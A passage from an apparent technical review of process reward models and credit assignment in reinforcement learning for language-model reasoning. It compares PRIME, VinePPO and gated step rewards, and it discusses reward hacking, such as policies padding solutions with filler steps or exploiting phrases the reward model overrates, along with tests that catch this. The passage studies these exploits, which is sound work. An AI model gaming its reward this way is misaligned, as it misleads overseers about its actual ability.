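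Frequent updates reduce the harm from an outdated reward model. If the policy starts using a phrase that the reward model scores too highly, and the solutions containing it fail, the next update lowers the reward for that phrase, but if those solutions succeed for other reasons, the reward can stay too high. PRIME's answer check also misses false steps in solutions with right answers, so those solutions count as evidence in favour of the false steps.

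This type of reward model may not need rollout labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced it and found that further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve it. Yet error locations from the same dataset helped CRM greatly, so the value of rollout labels evidently depends on how the reward model uses them.

PRIME can't be used where nobody can check the outcome. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to AI agents by learning from comparisons between two attempts at a task. It describes PRIME as limited to outcomes that are either right or wrong, but Cui and colleagues scored programs in their coding tasks by the share of tests passed.

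### Fresh rollouts instead of a reward model

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use rollouts without training a reward model on them. At each step of a solution, the current policy writes several continuations. The share that reach the right answer, $\hat V(s_t)$, is a soft label with the policy as its own completer, and the step's advantage is the change in that share:

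$$\hat A_t = \hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1})$$

For the final step, the solution's own outcome replaces $\hat V(s_t)$. The policy learns from $\hat A_t$, and the method then discards the continuations.

VinePPO's value estimates are as noisy as other rollout labels. With the default of nine continuations and true values of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.24. But the noise is new each time and unrelated to the step's wording, so the policy can't learn to write text that triggers it. A PRM trained on the same rollouts could learn their errors and consistently score certain text too high or too low. VinePPO also avoids a mismatch between completer and policy, because the policy completes its own solutions.

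With VinePPO, as with progress rewards, padding earns nothing on average. The policy is its own prover, so the average update points in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone. VinePPO is therefore best understood as a more precise way to train on outcomes, and it can't penalise a false step that the policy usually repairs or wrong reasoning that leads to a memorised answer.

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with ordinary PPO, in which a separate network predicts the step values. They measured the true values with 256 continuations per step and tested how well each method identified the best of five possible next steps. For most of training, PPO's network did little better than chance, while VinePPO usually identified the best step. VinePPO also reached higher accuracy on GSM8K and MATH than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested. Increasing VinePPO's continuations from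 one to three and then nine improved its results further.

### Combining step scores with checked answers

Most of these designs add step scores to an outcome reward, so a policy can still give up some outcome reward for higher step scores. Gating prevents this by rewarding the reasoning only when the outcome is right. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gives the example of Posterior-GRPO, which rewards the reasoning behind a program only if the program runs successfully. This stops wrong solutions from earning reward through their step scores, but a policy can still gain by padding correct ones.

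A related rule, which made solutions grow longest in Rahman and colleagues' experiments, withholds credit when the PRM's rating of a step conflicts with its rating of the whole solution. This spares correct steps in rejected solutions from the penalty and denies credit to wrong steps in accepted ones. The rule reached 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. Simple combinations of components are easier to test. One test is to add filler steps to a solution, or cut it short, and check whether the reward rises. This takes seconds and would have caught several of the exploits in the previous section before training.

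### Comparisons at equal compute

VinePPO provides the strongest comparison of total training time. Its iterations were up to five times slower than PPO's for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as slow for one with 7 billion, because it generates continuations from each step. Even so, on the same hardware, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds of the time for the larger one. Both methods trained on the same outcome reward, so the result is evidence for better credit assignment, not for learned step scores. The time savings may shrink for long solutions. At nine continuations per step, a 20-step solution needs about 180, and reasoning models often write far more than 20 steps.

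Comparisons of learned step rewards with answer-check training usually count training steps. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, matched the accuracy of answer-check training in about 30% of the steps, and Cui and colleagues report a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency for theirs, PRIME. These figures leave out some of the labeling and computation. PURE needs human labels and a trained PRM before the first step, while PRIME has to run and update a second model throughout training.

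A PRM can add a lot of compute. Rahman and colleagues beat the answer check with a 14-billion-parameter PRM that writes out its reasoning about every solution, while their policy has 7 billion parameters. If the PRM writes as much text as the policy, generation takes about three times as much compute as with an answer check. With the same compute, the answer-check run could sample 48 solutions per problem instead of 16.

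No 2026 comparison seems to have given outcome-only training the extra compute that a process reward model uses. Forbes and colleagues tested stored solutions, and Zhang, Shan and colleagues' main results compare accuracy without controlling for compute. A fair test would count the compute used for labelling, training and running the reward model, then let the outcome-only run use the same amount for more samples or updates. It would also need to continue well past the point where policies hacked the reward in earlier runs.
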